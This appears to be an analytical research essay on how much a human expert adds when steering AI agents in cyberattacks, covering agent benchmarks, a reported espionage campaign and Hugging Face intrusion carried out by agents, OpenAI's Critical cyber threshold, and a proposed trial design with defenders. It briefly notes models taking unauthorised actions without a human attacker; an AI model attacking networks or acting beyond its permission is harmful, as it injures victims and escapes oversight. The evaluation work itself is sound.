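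More elaborate software can still make results more consistent. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), nine models attacked a test network through an execution layer. Five, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, completed every attack chain in about two hours. The models did equally well on simple techniques, and the newer generations had their largest advantage on complex ones with many connected actions. On one of these, Astra produced correct commands on the first attempt in every run, while all the other models had to retry. The newer models had therefore improved both at staying coherent over a sequence and at writing correct commands.

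### One expert and a thousand targets

Suppose the expert in the first example takes four hours to steer an attack and works 40 hours a week, which is enough time to help with 10 attacks. If the agent attacks 100 networks that week, it breaks into 6 of the 10 with help and 9 of the other 90 without help. The total is 15, compared with 10 if the agent had worked alone. The expert's help raises the number of break-ins by half, although it makes success six times as likely on each network the expert works on.

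With 1,000 networks, the totals are 105 and 100, and the expert hardly matters. If the expert can steer m attacks out of N, then

break-ins with the expert ÷ break-ins without = 1 + 5m/N

The 5 comes from the sixfold advantage. Multiplying a model's autonomous results across many targets by six would make sense only if an expert were available for every target.

The calculation matters most for criminals who will attack any victim they can. A spy agency that wants one company's secrets can assign its best people to that company and get the full advantage of their expertise. One expert may also be able to supervise several agents. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected, a person spent 10 minutes or less reviewing some phases that had taken the model up to 4 hours. At 10 minutes for every 4 hours, one person could in principle supervise 24 agents.

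In practice, several agents would sometimes need help at once, and the expert would have to catch up on each one before giving useful advice. Those 10 minutes were also mostly spent approving the model's recommendations, which is quicker than working out why it is stuck. The expert could save time by helping only the most promising runs, but would need a reliable way to identify them.

An attacker with many possible victims might also do better to spend money on extra agent runs than on an expert. The most expensive experiment with Incalmo cost about $15 in model fees. Lin and colleagues paid their professionals $200 an hour, which would cover about 13 such runs.

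### When the expert makes things worse

The rescue formula used earlier assumes that an expert only ever fixes mistakes. Real people also override decisions that were right. Suppose an expert rescues a failed step with probability r but spoils a successful one with probability d. The agent's success rate per step changes from p to

p′ = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r

The expert improves the result only if they rescue more steps than they spoil, which means (1 − p)r must be greater than pd. A more reliable agent leaves fewer failures to rescue and more good steps to spoil. If the expert rescues 80% of failures (r = 0.8), they help a 90% reliable agent as long as they spoil fewer than about 1 in 11 good steps. For a 99% reliable agent, that limit falls to about 1 in 124.

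On a 32-step attack, an expert who rescues 80% of failed steps and spoils 2% of good ones would raise the 90% agent's chance of success from 3% to 29%. The same expert would lower the 99% agent's chance from 72% to 49%.

The tests with people and AI suggest that such harm is possible, because weaker teams sometimes lost time with AI and students often did not outscore the models or the better agents. An expert's plan can also hinder a model. In the experiment by Mamun and colleagues, the plan seemed to make Gemini 3 Pro do worse on the first attack, although the model did better with the plan on the second.

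Even an expert who makes no mistakes takes time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took 17,613 actions. If a person had spent ten seconds approving each one, the approvals would have taken about 49 hours. On a monitored network, that delay could give defenders time to respond.

A sensible expert could leave the agent alone until it was clearly stuck, rather than approve every action. The pair should then rarely do worse than the agent alone, provided the expert can recognise when the agent is stuck and resist interfering when it is merely doing something unfamiliar. Telling the two apart may become harder as models find routes that experts would not have tried. So when a trial finds that an expert adds little, the model may need no help, or the expert may be helping in some runs and doing harm in others.

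### What an autonomous score can be used for

An autonomous score is the right measure when no skilled person is involved, as when a beginner can only give the agent a goal, or a model begins an attack without being asked. It is also useful for comparing models that have the same software, budget and targets. An expert who is willing to let the agent work alone should do at least about as well as the agent does by itself, so the score is a rough minimum for the pair. But it doesn't show how much better the pair could do, or how much the model improves on what the expert could do without it.

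"Critical" is the highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits "without human intervention". The second is that it can devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

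GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive this rating. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule the rating out, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had the lower rating "High".

A model below the Critical threshold could still help an expert a great deal. For example, a model that can complete 31 of the 32 steps of a novel attack on a hardened target, but always needs an expert for the last, does not meet the second condition because it cannot finish from a goal alone. Yet it might save the expert weeks of work, or make possible an attack the expert could not have managed. Conversely, a model could meet the Critical threshold without raising a particular expert's success rate, if that expert already succeeded nearly every time. The model could still be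 very dangerous, because many copies could attack at once and people without the expert's skill could use them.

OpenAI does take help to people into account. Particle News reports that OpenAI's High level includes models that could assist with stealthy intrusions into companies. But High covers a wide range, so a model that saves an expert an afternoon and one that does nearly the whole attack could both be rated High. OpenAI's definition does not imply that a model rated "not Critical" is little help to an expert, and it would be wrong to read the rating that way.

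It is still reasonable to draw a line at the absence of human intervention, because when a model no longer needs an expert, the number of experts no longer limits the number of attacks. OpenAI also says its safeguards have to cover unauthorised actions by the model itself, where there may be no human attacker. However, that risk also exists below the Critical threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, was rated only High.

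Even this rating relied on experts, because OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with assessments led by specialists. In those assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploit chains. OpenAI does not say in its announcement how much the specialists guided the model. A record of what they told it would be valuable evidence, since the threshold depends on the absence of human intervention.

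### A test of the expert's contribution

To measure what an expert adds, researchers would need to compare experts working with agents against experts alone, agents alone, and agents given cheaper kinds of help than a live expert. The last comparison would show whether a live expert is needed.

| Arm | What a comparison with the expert–agent pair would show |
|---|---|
| Expert with ordinary tools but no AI | How much AI helps the expert |
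| Agent alone | How much the expert helps the agent |
| Agent that revises itself after failures | What the expert adds beyond extra computing |
| Agent with an expert's written plan | What live help adds beyond a good plan |
| Agent with a list of known weaknesses | What the expert adds beyond information about the target |
| Agent with a non-expert | How much of the help requires expertise |

The arm with a list of weaknesses is necessary because giving a model information can improve its results in a way that looks like better chaining. *RangeFactory* tested four models on networks where an attack has to pass through several machines. All four did substantially better when they were told which services to target and which known flaws those services had, with no help during the attack. Even with this information, GPT-5.6 Luna completed only 23.5% of the attacks.

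The same benchmark could help researchers work around the shortage of experts. It has 287 different attack chains, each set in four matched networks. Each expert could attack some chains alone and others of similar difficulty with an agent, in random order, so differences in skill between experts would matter much less. No expert should see the same chain twice, even in a different network. The experts would also need to practice with the agent beforehand, or the test would partly measure how quickly they learned to use it.

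#### Logging each intervention

Success rates would show whether the expert helped, but not whether the help was chaining. To find that out, researchers would have to record each of the expert's messages and actions, when it happened and what the expert had just seen. Reviewers who did not know the outcome could then sort these interventions into chaining and other help. Telling the agent to abandon a path or use an earlier discovery counts as chaining, but writing an exploit, supplying a fact about the target or rejecting a false result does not. The record should also include the minutes the expert spent reading without intervening, since that is part of the expert's effort.

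A simulated network allows a more direct test. Each time the expert intervenes, researchers could save the state of the network and the agent's memory, then continue from that point several times with the intervention and several times without it. If 8 of 10 runs reach the next stage with the intervention and 3 of 10 without it, the intervention probably mattered. If the figures are 8 and 7, the agent would probably have recovered anyway. This method would also reveal advice that made things worse, and each hour of expert time would produce many more results.

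Researchers would use copies made this way to measure the value of one intervention at a time. Some advice may help only when combined with later advice, so they would still need complete runs with the expert present throughout.

#### Matching time and tokens

Every arm should have the same time limit, and the arms with an agent should have the same model, tools and token budget. The time limit and the token budget are both needed because an agent may use few tokens while it waits an hour for the expert's answer, and an expert may finish quickly by having the agent try many things at once. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the budget until an agent's score stops rising.

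*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) argues that budget comparisons are most convincing when they use the same model, benchmark and completed run. Researchers can see how far a finished run had got at any smaller budget, but not how far it would have got with a larger one. DeepSeek V4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget in that study, but it had run under a low limit, so there was little extra spending to examine. In a test with experts, researchers should set high limits and record progress continuously so that they can compare the arms at many budgets afterwards.

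A comparison at equal total cost would be tougher for the expert. At $200 an hour, 20 hours of expert time costs $4,000, which would pay for about 24 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. If 24 tries by the agent do as well as one try with an expert, an attacker who can retry freely has little reason to hire the expert. But if the first failure alerts the target, the other 23 runs may be worthless.

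#### Adding a defender

Researchers should therefore run every arm both with and without an active defender. *Cochise* concludes that undefended practice networks have become too easy to measure further progress, and recommends hardened networks, multi-stage attacks and active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) shows one way to add defenders. It first let two models attack Incalmo's test networks undefended, then put AI defenders on two of the networks. In one set-up, a single defender guarded an important machine. In another, every machine had its own defender, with 6 on the smaller network and 30 on the larger one.

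Two defender models, one of them small enough to run on embedded devices, prevented the attacker from capturing the same share of flags as each other, although their costs differed considerably. If that holds elsewhere, a cheap AI defender may be good enough for a large trial. It would also be more consistent than a human security team, which would learn from one run to the next. Researchers could then use a smaller set of runs against human defenders to check whether the AI defenders had missed something that people would notice.

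The score in these runs should include whether the attack succeeded, whether the defender detected the attacker, and how long the defender took to respond. An expert might add little on an undefended network, where the agent can recover by trying again, and much more on a defended one, where a single bad decision ends the attack. The opposite could also happen if the agent succeeds by acting faster than the defender and the expert slows it down.
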